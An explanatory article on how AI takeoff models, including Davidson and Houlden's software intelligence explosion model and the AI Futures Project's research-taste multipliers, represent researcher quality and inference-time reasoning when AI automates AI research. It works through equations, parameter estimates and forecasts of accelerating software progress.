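# How AI takeoff models represent researcher quality bought with inference compute

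## Takeoff models and the software feedback parameter

A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast artificial intelligence improves as AI takes over the work of AI research. It produces a growth path, which shows how long AI takes to double on some measure of efficiency or capability and whether the next doubling comes sooner or later than the one before. Economists and forecasters build these models to find out whether automated research would fade after an early burst, climb steadily or keep accelerating. The accelerating case is usually called an "intelligence explosion", after the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows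 that even complete automation of research can fail to produce one if new ideas get harder to find quickly enough.

AI improves through hardware, meaning more or better chips, and through software, meaning everything else: algorithms, training data, post-training (the further training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) and techniques for running the finished model. The central case in this literature is software progress on a fixed stock of hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give two reasons for studying this case first. AI systems are rapidly getting better at software research, and software improvements can be used in further research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software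 Intelligence Explosion?*, add that most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking or limiting chips, and would not keep up with a feedback loop that needs no new ones. Holding hardware fixed is a conservative simplification, because companies will presumably keep buying chips, which makes an acceleration more likely than the fixed-hardware case implies.

### The law of motion

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. Let S be the level of software and L the amount of research labour. Then

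growth rate of S = k × L^p × S^(−β)

where k is a constant that sets the units. The growth rate is proportional, so a value of 0.1 a month means that software improves by a tenth of its current level each month.

The parallel exponent, p, measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress: doubling their number multiplies the pace by 2^p. Modellers usually put p at 1 or below, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The difficulty exponent, β, measures how quickly further gains get harder to find as software improves. Gains get harder to find because each idea can be found only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training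 data.

With a fixed human staff, L stays where it is while S rises, so the growth rate falls. Automation changes L. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware H, and that S measures how many AI researchers each unit of hardware can support. Then L = H × S, and substituting this into the law gives

growth rate of S = k × (H × S)^p × S^(−β) = k × H^p × S^(p−β)

Everything in front of the last term is constant. If p is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If p is smaller, progress slows down. If the two are equal, software grows at a constant exponential rate. The feedback parameter r = p/β expresses the same comparison as one number with a threshold at 1. (Notation varies. In Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which makes the same substitution, r stands for 1 + p − β. The threshold is still 1, but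 the values differ.)

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last. Two researchers then need three months to write six papers, four researchers need four and a half months to write eighteen, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes a month and a half, each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings take eight months in total. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the workforce doubles.

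If p = 0.3 and β = 0.25, for example, then r = 1.2. These exponents are illustrative rather than estimated, though 1.2 is also the central value that Tadepalli lists for the model by Davidson and Houlden. When software doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, which by itself multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, a rise of about 23%. The remaining ideas are harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.25), a fall of about 16%. The two factors multiply to 2^0.05, so the growth rate rises by about 3.5% and each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last.

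Progress accelerates in that case, but very gradually. Whether r exceeds 1 determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, and how quickly that happens depends on the gap between p and β. The table below shows how much the gap matters. The first two rows are illustrations with the same r, and the third is a calculation by Chan and colleagues from published estimates. All three assume constant exponents and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

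| p | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 97% | about 10 years |
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 89% | about 3 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | about 17 months |

In the first row, software would have to improve by a factor of 10^20 before progress ran ten times faster, which is too large a range to trust constant exponents. The third row has a p above 1, which means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. The usual theory excludes this. Lowering p to 1 while keeping r at 1.39 lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

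Economists can estimate r before AI has automated anything. When labour and software both grow at steady rates, L^p × S^(−β) has to stay constant, so p times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Therefore r is software's growth rate divided by labour's, or the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research-staff growth of 0.86 a year (both in logarithmic units) and gets 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Eth and Davidson put r at roughly 1 to 4 from historical data, then cut this to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli's interval and Eth and Davidson's reduced range both include values above and below the threshold, and a modest change in how a model counts research labour could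 push an estimate like 1.07 below it.

Humans still do part of the work, so the feedback loop is not yet running by itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of AI benchmarks, has recently raised research productivity by around 9%, short of the 15% that a self-sustaining acceleration would need. They think the 9% figure has been rising.

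### Training efficiency and runtime efficiency

Software has at least two kinds of efficiency, which affect the feedback loop differently, but the derivation treated software as a single quantity, S.

Training efficiency describes how little compute it takes to train a model to a given capability. If a better algorithm or cleaner data cuts the compute needed to a third, a developer can use that smaller amount to reach the same capability, or use the full amount to train a more capable model. Researchers therefore use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, as a scale of capability. The best guess in a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI is that training efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.

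Runtime efficiency, written E below, is how much output of a given quality a model produces per unit of inference hardware, the hardware that runs finished models. Tadepalli's main evidence on E is the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. That compute shrinks by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of better hardware.

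The step L = H × S is close to plain arithmetic if S is runtime efficiency, because halving the compute each AI researcher uses lets twice as many run on the same chips. If S is training efficiency, the gain is better researchers rather than more of them, so the modeler has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues get the same equation in both cases, but for training efficiency they have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to S, which they call "potentially questionable". Yet most published estimates of r measure how fast training efficiency responds to research effort, and the models then use these estimates as if they described runtime efficiency.

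### What a runtime saving can buy

Suppose a software improvement lets an AI researcher run on a tenth of the compute with no change in quality. A developer with fixed hardware can use the freed compute in several ways.

One use of extra inference compute is to run more copies of the AI researchers, for example ten times as many in parallel, each as good as before. The law of motion describes this use, and the exponent p discounts the extra copies because they get in each other's way.

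An AI developer can use inference compute to run its AI researchers faster. The number of researchers stays the same, but each does ten days of thinking in one. Faster researchers suit work in which every step depends on the one before, because extra copies cannot start a step before its inputs exist. Running researchers faster does not shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

A developer can also use inference compute for longer reasoning on each decision. The number of researchers and the rate of decisions stay the same, but each researcher uses ten times as much computation to choose the next experiment or interpret the last one, which may improve the decisions. The reasoning budget, b, is the inference compute used per research decision, relative to some baseline. A developer can also combine more copies, faster copies and longer reasoning, for example by doubling the copies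 and giving each a fivefold reasoning budget.

Reasoning models made this third use possible. A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and every token takes computation. Earlier chatbots went straight to the answer, but a reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes this as spending appreciable computing resources at the time of use to get hard questions right, which costs money and takes longer. The developer can therefore raise or lower the model's quality on a given question from one run to the next without retraining it.

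Longer reasoning is only one way to buy researcher quality with inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes three methods: extending a single line of reasoning, sampling many complete answers and then voting on them or checking them, and searching through partial solutions while dropping the bad ones early. The paper warns against treating these methods as interchangeable under a single budget number, because they need different amounts of compute and fail in different ways. Sampling also makes it harder to tell researcher quality from quantity. If ten runs of a model vote on which experiment to try next, their compute belongs in the reasoning budget because they produce one decision, even though they look like ten copies.

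Extra inference compute usually helps if the developer spends it well. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared the common methods on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than thirty billion tokens. No single method was best in every case, but performance rose steadily with the compute budget when each type of model used the method that suited it best. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which well-allocated reasoning lets a small model beat a larger one on hard problems, but cautions that such gains depend on the task and on the search or checking method. Reasoning benchmarks also differ from research, where the right answer may take months to become clear.

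Estimates of the AI workforce already include the reasoning budget, but only implicitly. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a company could run by dividing OpenAI's capacity of about 10^13 tokens a day by the number of tokens that correspond to one researcher's working day. This gives 20 million researchers if a working day takes 500,000 tokens, or two million if it takes five million. The hardware is the same in both cases, and the headcount alone cannot show whether the two million do better work. Eth and Davidson consider a more extreme case, in which the first AI able to do all AI research has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million such systems would do the work of only a few thousand people until efficiency gains reduced the thinking time required.

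Takeoff models handle this choice differently. Davidson and Houlden's model converts software gains into more copies, while AI 2027 and its successor give a separate multiplier to research taste, the skill of choosing research directions and learning from results. Counting only copies could overstate or understate progress. Tadepalli objects that the standard law lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one, so that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is as implausible as it sounds, a copies-only model exaggerates what a growing number of identical researchers can achieve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that such a model could instead underestimate progress. It calls the copies-only process an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as something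 of a lower bound, because AI could also work on its own intelligence and the best path presumably combines the two.

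## Counting every software gain as more copies

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. Their scenario starts when the company could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, hardware stays fixed and the AI's own research improves the software. The simulation is a short loop of arithmetic, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and most of the paper is about choosing its inputs. Researcher quality affects several of these inputs, but they convert every gain in quality into an equivalent number of extra copies before running the loop.

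### The equations

Apart from constants that only set the units, the model has three equations:

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

S and L again stand for software and research labour, which rise together because AI does all the research. C is the compute available for experiments, which stays constant, and R is the research input that labour and experiments produce together.

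The exponent λ describes diminishing returns to parallel work. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.6, so doubling research input multiplies the pace of progress by 2^0.6, or about 1.5, instead of 2. They know of no good evidence for this value. They set the exponent α, labour's share of research input, at 0.5, assuming that thinking and experiments contribute equally to software progress. Doubling labour without adding experiment compute therefore raises R by a factor of only about 1.4.

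With C constant, the three equations combine into a growth rate proportional to S^(λα−β). This is the usual law of motion with p = λα, or 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Their central estimate of r is 1.2, which implies that β is 0.25, so progress at first accelerates only very gradually. (Multiplying labour by compute also implies that enough extra labour can always make up for scarce experiments, which is a disputed assumption.)

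Software cannot improve forever, so the model has a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden guess that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (OOMs) below its limits when AI takes over the research. After each doubling, they subtract a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. At the central settings, progress therefore accelerates slightly for a while and then slows down.

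### What counts as a doubling of software

In the simplest case, software doubles when the same hardware can run twice as many copies of the AI. Better software also makes AI more capable and lets it think faster, and Davidson and Houlden convert those gains into copies too. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it raises the pace of AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition lets them set L equal to S even though many software gains add no researchers.

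A given gain in quality counts as more copies when p is lower, because each extra copy then contributes less. At p = 0.3, doubling the copies speeds up progress by about 23%, so an improvement in judgement with the same effect counts as one doubling. An improvement that makes progress twice as fast counts as a tenfold increase in copies, because 10^0.3 is about 2. The paper's range for p runs from 0.15 to 0.6, and that same improvement would count as about 100 times as many copies at the low end and about 3 times as many at the high end. These conversions are illustrations calculated from the definition, not figures from the paper.

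The simulation nevertheless draws p and r independently. Davidson and Houlden defend this because their best evidence is about r, which they can infer from historical growth rates without knowing p. That works for measured efficiency but less well for capability, because even when a capability gain's effect on the pace of research is known, the number of copies it is equivalent to depends on p.

The unit also changes how fast software seems to have been improving. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that training efficiency doubles every eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include post-training, and then to three because doubling training efficiency allows more capable models, which they value more than twice as many copies. In their units, half of the measured speed of recent software progress therefore comes from a judgement about what capability is worth.

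The model assumes that each doubling of copies speeds up research by the same proportion, however many copies there already are. This is hard to believe if the copies are billions of identical researchers. But because the model also expresses quality in copies, most of the later "copies" may stand for better researchers. The assumption is then that better judgement keeps speeding up research at a steady rate, which is at least possible.

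Ho and Whitfill write in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that there are minimal data on whether doubling researchers' intelligence is as good as doubling their number. They add that accounting for intelligence could move r in either direction. If research responds very strongly to intelligence, r should be higher. But if intelligence is also what research produces, it has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would make r lower. Davidson and Houlden count capability gains as worth more than efficiency gains, so including them raises their estimate of r.

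### The jump when AI takes over the research

Before any feedback begins, progress speeds up because the company suddenly has many more researchers and they work much faster. Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of this jump in several ways, including one that uses the model's own exponents.

Having 30 times as many copies multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), which is 30^0.3, or about 2.8. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together they make progress about 15 times faster. Speed has the larger exponent because the 0.6 is λ, the discount for researchers duplicating each other's work, which applies only to researchers working in parallel.

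The difference between the two exponents is large when restated in copies. By the paper's plain count, the jump multiplies cognitive labour by 900, which is 30 times 30. But 900 ordinary copies at human speed would speed up progress only 7.7 times. Matching the full 15 would take about 8,700 of them, because thinking 30 times as fast is worth about 290 copies. (Both figures are illustrations that use the paper's exponents.)

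The calculation has an exponent for copies and another for speed, but none for quality, because it assumes the AI researchers are exactly as capable as the people they replace. Suppose the company ran 3 copies per human instead of 30 and used the freed compute to let each copy reason ten times as long about every decision. The copies' contribution would fall from 2.8 to 1.4, and the total speed-up from about 15 to about 7.6. Better decisions might offset some or all of that loss, but the formula leaves them out, so trading copies for longer reasoning always lowers the calculated speed-up.

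Davidson and Houlden's other evidence is mostly surveys. Five AI researchers estimated how much such a workforce would speed up AI progress as a whole. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden double this to 10 for software alone, because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Adding up separate sources of speed-up gave 28, and interviews about working with less compute gave 21. The AI 2027 forecast, which they also cite, estimates 5 times for an AI that excels at coding and 417 times for one that matches the best human researchers in every part of the job. Most of the estimates are within a factor of three of one another, but the 417 suggests that the jump could depend far more on the researchers' quality than on their number or speed.

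They settle on a range from 2 to 32 with a median of 8. This is below most of the estimates because less capable AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

### How 1.4 becomes 1.2

After the jump, r determines whether progress keeps speeding up. No one can yet observe AI running its own research, so Davidson and Houlden begin with a historical estimate and adjust it five times.

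| Step | Change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More capable models from the same training compute | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | about 4 |
| No growth in compute for experiments | judgement | about 3 |
| Fixed scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

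The starting value comes from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for measuring how research effort turns into progress. For computer vision, it measures output by a single figure, the doubling of training efficiency every nine months between 2012 and 2022. It measures effort by the number of people who published papers on deep learning for vision. Combining these with deliberately vague prior assumptions gives a median r of 1.44, with a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42.

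Davidson and Houlden call this the best-quality data on the question. The researchers who produced the estimate are less enthusiastic about it. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of their work, gives more weight to data from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. That data includes 255 measurements of progress and daily records of how many tests the developers ran. The estimate for Stockfish is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

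For Stockfish, dividing the growth of output by the growth of effort would have given an r of about 2.4, nearly three times the value from the full analysis. In computer vision, this simple ratio is 1.45, almost equal to the fitted median, but the agreement is not reassuring because a single data point can't be used to test whether the model fits. However, chess engines are less like modern AI than image recognition is, and Ho and Whitfill later got a central estimate for language models above the one for computer vision, again with wide uncertainty.

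The first adjustment adds researcher quality to r. Davidson and Houlden judge that doubling training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies if the developer uses the gain to train a more capable model. Their estimates range from about 1.7 doublings, based on small machine-learning experiments, to about 2.5, based on studies of human productivity. This adjustment changes r more than any other, and without it the remaining adjustments would leave r at about 0.6.

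The computer-vision figure covers only a model's original training, so they add a factor of 1.45 for post-training. This includes fine-tuning, better prompts, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. They think faster thinking could make the factor large, but they expect diminishing returns to post-training improvements. Eth and Davidson had allowed a factor of up to 2 for much the same gains.

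The remaining adjustments lower r. To account for the lack of growth in experiment compute, Davidson and Houlden reduce it only from 4 to 3. They think the most useful experiments are close in size to the largest training runs, and that companies could not run many more of these as compute grew because the runs grew too.

They then make a larger cut to r to account for the growing scale of hardware. Each new generation of hardware let researchers look for algorithms that work only at that scale, where nobody had yet found the easy gains. To estimate progress without this help, they use an OpenAI study that measured the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition performance. Efficiency doubled every 16 months by that measure, compared with every 9 months in the Epoch estimate, so they multiply r by 9/16.

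The comparison is only a rough match for their scenario. They point out that the hardware needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks over time, so progress at a truly fixed scale might be slightly faster. The factor also reduces the whole running total, including the gains from post-training, although those gains were not measured on image recognition and depend less on large hardware.

The last adjustment accounts for research becoming less productive before AI takes it over. If software is about 10 OOMs from its limits and r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero over that distance, r falls by 0.17 for each OOM of progress. Davidson and Houlden expect roughly three OOMs of progress by 2030, which would lower r to 1.2.

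The two upward factors multiply r by 2.9, and the next two steps remove more than half of that increase. The final value is a little below the starting value of 1.4. This closeness is little evidence that the estimate is reliable, because the final value depends on large corrections in opposite directions, several of them based on judgement.

### The range and the forecasts

Davidson and Houlden let r range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three either side of 1.2. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, so each doubling within the range is equally likely. About 58% of the probability lies above r = 1, which is why they say software progress will "probably (~60%)" accelerate after the initial jump. Forethought published both this model and *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate*, which puts the chance that the software feedback loop can sustain acceleration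 by itself at about 50%.

They then run the model many times, drawing values from their ranges for r, p, the initial jump and the distance to the ceiling. They report the results in years of total AI progress at recent rates, including progress from hardware. Since they credit software with half of that progress, three years of AI progress means six years of software progress. The "model" column below shows their results. The last column is an illustrative calculation that uses only their range for the initial jump. It assumes that software then improves at that constant speed without reaching a ceiling.

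| Outcome | Model | Constant speed after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years of progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years of progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

The one-year forecasts hardly change when the feedback loop is removed. Progress accelerates in some runs and fades in others, and these effects roughly cancel out over a year. Most of the forecast progress comes from the initial jump. At the median, software progress is eight times faster from the first day, which yields four years of AI progress in a year even if r is exactly 1. Feedback matters much more for the four-month forecasts, because very rapid bursts require progress to speed up after the jump.

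Quality therefore affects the forecasts through both r, which depends on the conversion into copies, and the initial jump, which depends on how good the first fully automated researchers are. A model that allowed for longer reasoning would need to account for its effect on both.

Davidson and Houlden trust their broad conclusions more than their numbers. They think AI progress over a year could quite possibly be more than 3 times faster than recently, and perhaps more than 10 times, but they don't expect 30 times without a major change in how AI works. Allowing for the time needed to retrain models barely changes the results. In another version of the model, AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, and the chance of ten years of progress within one year rises to 32%. But that version also starts with r at 1.7 and a more distant ceiling, because it simulates the early progress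 that the main version already deducts.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models feedback between fields of research, and between research and the wider economy that pays for it. In its simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years.

### Counting efficiency alone

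Converting capability into copies is the most speculative part of the estimate, and Davidson and Houlden check in an appendix whether r would still exceed 1 without it. They return to the estimate of 1.4 from computer vision and count only the gains that make AI cheaper to run.

They first have to lower the figure, because it is based on training efficiency rather than runtime efficiency. If researchers can get the same performance from a model half the size, running it takes half as much compute. Training it takes a quarter as much, because each piece of data requires half the compute and a smaller model needs only about half the data. When gains come from shrinking models, a fourfold improvement in training efficiency therefore means only a twofold improvement in runtime efficiency. Other kinds of improvement help training and running about equally. They conclude that r should fall by up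 to a factor of 2 and choose a value of about 1.

They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that cut running costs after training. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one, remove unneeded parts of a network, store its numbers less precisely, send easy tasks to cheaper models or reuse earlier results.

The initial reduction may be too large, because runtime efficiency in image recognition, the field the 1.4 comes from, improved about as fast as training efficiency. According to the OpenAI figures that Eth and Davidson report, the compute needed to run image-recognition systems at a given level of performance halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, and the compute needed to train them halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019.

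Davidson and Houlden conclude that r still seems fairly likely to exceed 1 when capability gains are left out. However, this efficiency-only estimate of 1 to 2 is not directly comparable with their main estimate of 1.2. The main estimate includes reductions for fixed experiment compute, fixed hardware scale and returns that worsen before full automation. The efficiency-only estimate includes none of these, and the first two alone would lower it to about 0.4 to 0.8. The appendix is therefore weak evidence that efficiency gains alone could sustain an acceleration. In the main estimate, r stays above 1 only because capability gains are converted into copies.

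### Inference-time techniques are already in the total

Researcher quality plays a large part in this model, even though it has no variable of its own. Davidson and Houlden show this when they convert a result back into researchers. Six years of AI progress at recent rates would be a millionfold increase in effective compute. Using an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, they suggest that this could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million far more capable ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. The new researchers would surpass top human experts by about three times as much as top experts surpass median ones.

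In a rough calculation with the model's central values, most of the gain comes from better researchers. A millionfold increase in effective compute is about twenty doublings, each of which counts as two doublings of copies. Forty doublings at p = 0.3 would make research about 4,000 times faster if ideas did not get harder to find. A thousand times as many copies accounts for a factor of 8, and fourfold speed for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 250 comes from greater capability. The exponents are unlikely to hold over such a wide range.

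The model does not represent the choice of how to use inference compute. Because S combines copies, speed and capability in one number, a developer in the model cannot run fewer copies so that each can reason for longer. Using a single number also allows large gains of one kind to make up for small gains of another. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability and finds that progress keeps accelerating only if each improves fast enough.

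Adding the reasoning budget to the equations as a separate term would be one remedy, but it would count some gains twice, because Davidson and Houlden define software to include "inference-time techniques like o1" (o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model).

Suppose a company's hardware can run 1,000 AI researchers. A new technique lets each one benefit from reasoning ten times as long, so the company runs 100 researchers instead, who make as much progress as 2,000 of the old kind. Under Davidson and Houlden's definition, this counts as a doubling of software and raises L to 2,000. If a modeller then multiplies progress again because each researcher has ten times the reasoning budget, they count the same improvement twice.

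A modeller can avoid this by measuring software at a fixed reasoning budget. A training method that makes each step of reasoning more useful would count as better software, because it helps even at the same budget. Letting an unchanged model reason for ten times as long would count only as a larger budget. Many advances improve the software and also justify a larger budget. For example, o1's training made its reasoning more useful and made it worthwhile to buy more of it.

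Inference-time gains enter the published numbers in two places. One is the factor of 1.45 for post-training, which raises r. The other is the measured pace of recent progress, where Davidson and Houlden shorten the doubling time of training efficiency to six months. The original 1.4 includes no such gains, because it describes the training of image-recognition systems up to 2022. Neither the factor nor the doubling time isolates the effect of reasoning, and the paper acknowledges that the model does not separate capability gains from inference gains. Removing the whole factor of 1.45 would lower the central r from 1.2 to about 0.8. That would remove too much, because fine-tuning and better scaffolding also help an AI system that reasons no longer than before. The right r for a takeoff model with a separate reasoning term therefore lies between these two values.

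## Research taste as a multiplier in AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Davidson and Houlden express better judgement as extra copies, whereas the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, treats it as a separate multiplier on the pace of research. Its models focus on research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. If an AI system picks experiments that are twice as valuable, the same number of experiments yields twice as much progress.

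### Progress multipliers in AI 2027

The group first used this approach in AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence within about a year. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how quickly that could happen on fixed hardware. They define four milestones and guess how long human researchers would need to get from each one to the next without AI help. For each milestone, they also guess the progress multiplier, which is how much faster software research goes with AI of that level than without it.

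| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: far better than the best human AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
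| Artificial superintelligence: far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The simulation divides the human-only time by a multiplier that rises smoothly from one milestone to the next. Nineteen years of human research, done at 25 to 250 times the normal pace, takes about 0.3 years. The human-only times are very uncertain, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate.

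At each of the first three milestones, the company can run 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each working 30 times as fast as a human. The tenfold rise in the multiplier between the second milestone and the third therefore comes entirely from the AI systems' higher quality as researchers.

Kokotajlo and Lifland base the multiplier of 25 mainly on surveys. In one calculation, running researchers 30 times faster makes progress only 7 times faster, because each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by another 3, and raising them all to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. They roughly halve the product because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots, which gives 26. A second calculation, based on a survey about a similar hypothetical workforce, gives 24.

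The factor of 3 for 30 times as many researchers is close to the 2.8 in Davidson and Houlden's model. However, the factor of 3 includes some gains in quality, because Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the extra researchers to put 30 times more thought into designing each experiment and to debate what the results mean. A single researcher who reasons for longer might achieve some of the same improvement.

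A third calculation estimates the two sources separately, with a factor of 2 to 8 for "improved research taste via quantity" and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for improved taste via quality. Combined with the other speed-ups, these produce the multiplier of 417 that Davidson and Houlden cite. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that multiplier was too high and relied on the other two methods.

The later multipliers depend on one small survey. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if every researcher were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast, with experiment selection alone accounting for a factor of 3.25.

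By definition, a superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human. Kokotajlo and Lifland use only the gap in experiment selection, 3.25, because engineering would no longer be the main constraint. They square it to get about 10, which raises the multiplier from 25 to 250. Squaring magnifies any error in the survey. A gap of 2 would have given a multiplier of 100, and a gap of 5 a multiplier of 625.

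Kokotajlo and Lifland let taste multiply progress without diminishing returns because, they argue, an AI system with much better taste would choose different tasks. If its experiments are N times as valuable, research makes N times as much progress, even if each experiment takes as long as before. This is their reply to critics, who often argue that automation can't speed up research by more than a factor of 10 if a tenth of the work stays as slow as before. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that this limit applies to doing the same tasks faster.

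They also put r at about 4, far above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2. They think doubling r to allow for greater capability, as Davidson does, is too small an adjustment, because better algorithms may reach capabilities that the old ones could not reach with any amount of computing power. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never match the best chess programs even after billions of years of study. This is a reason to expect a higher r, but it doesn't support any particular value.

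### From coding labour to software progress

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the guessed multipliers with equations that cover both the years before AI takes over research and the takeoff afterwards. It also redefined the first two milestones. An Automated Coder can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the taste of the company's best researcher. The Superhuman AI Researcher no longer has to be 30 times as fast or as numerous as the humans it replaces.

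The model first calculates how much coding labour the company has. It divides coding into many tasks, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model splits the work between human and AI coders in the most productive way. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so very fast progress on some does little if others remain slow. The model then applies a discount for parallel work, so a hundred times as much coding labour counts as about ten times as much.

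Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, X, which measures how much experimental work the company gets done:

X = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is coding labour after the parallel discount. C is experiment compute, also discounted, so that a tenfold increase counts as about 4.5-fold. The weight α sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The central value of ρ is −0.155, and because it is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As coding labour grows without limit, the L term shrinks towards zero and X approaches a ceiling set by experiment compute. The forecasters are very unsure how high that ceiling is, with a 90% interval of 2 to about 200 times for how much unlimited coding labour could speed up research. Davidson and Houlden's model has no such ceiling.

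Research taste, T, then multiplies throughput, and the product drives the usual law of motion:

growth rate of S = T × X × S^(−β)

As S rises, so does effective compute, which determines both the share of coding that AI can do and the AI's research taste.

Taste is outside the equation for X, so doubling it doubles the pace of software progress no matter how scarce compute is. Once coding labour approaches its ceiling, only better taste and more compute can speed up research much further. This is why the AI Futures Project expects improvements in taste to drive any software intelligence explosion. It considers taste a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers, which Davidson and Houlden use.

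### How the model sets research taste

Human research taste in the model follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median researcher at the company has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5, so a researcher two standard deviations above the median has a taste of about 2.3.

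AI taste uses the same scale. Each time effective compute grows by a given factor, the AI moves up by a fixed number of standard deviations. Since each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount, AI taste follows a power law:

AI taste ∝ (effective compute)^m

The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. In the December version's median case, m = 0.248, so effective compute has to grow about 16-fold for taste to double. It has to grow about 200-fold for an AI's taste to rise from the median researcher's level to the 99.9th percentile.

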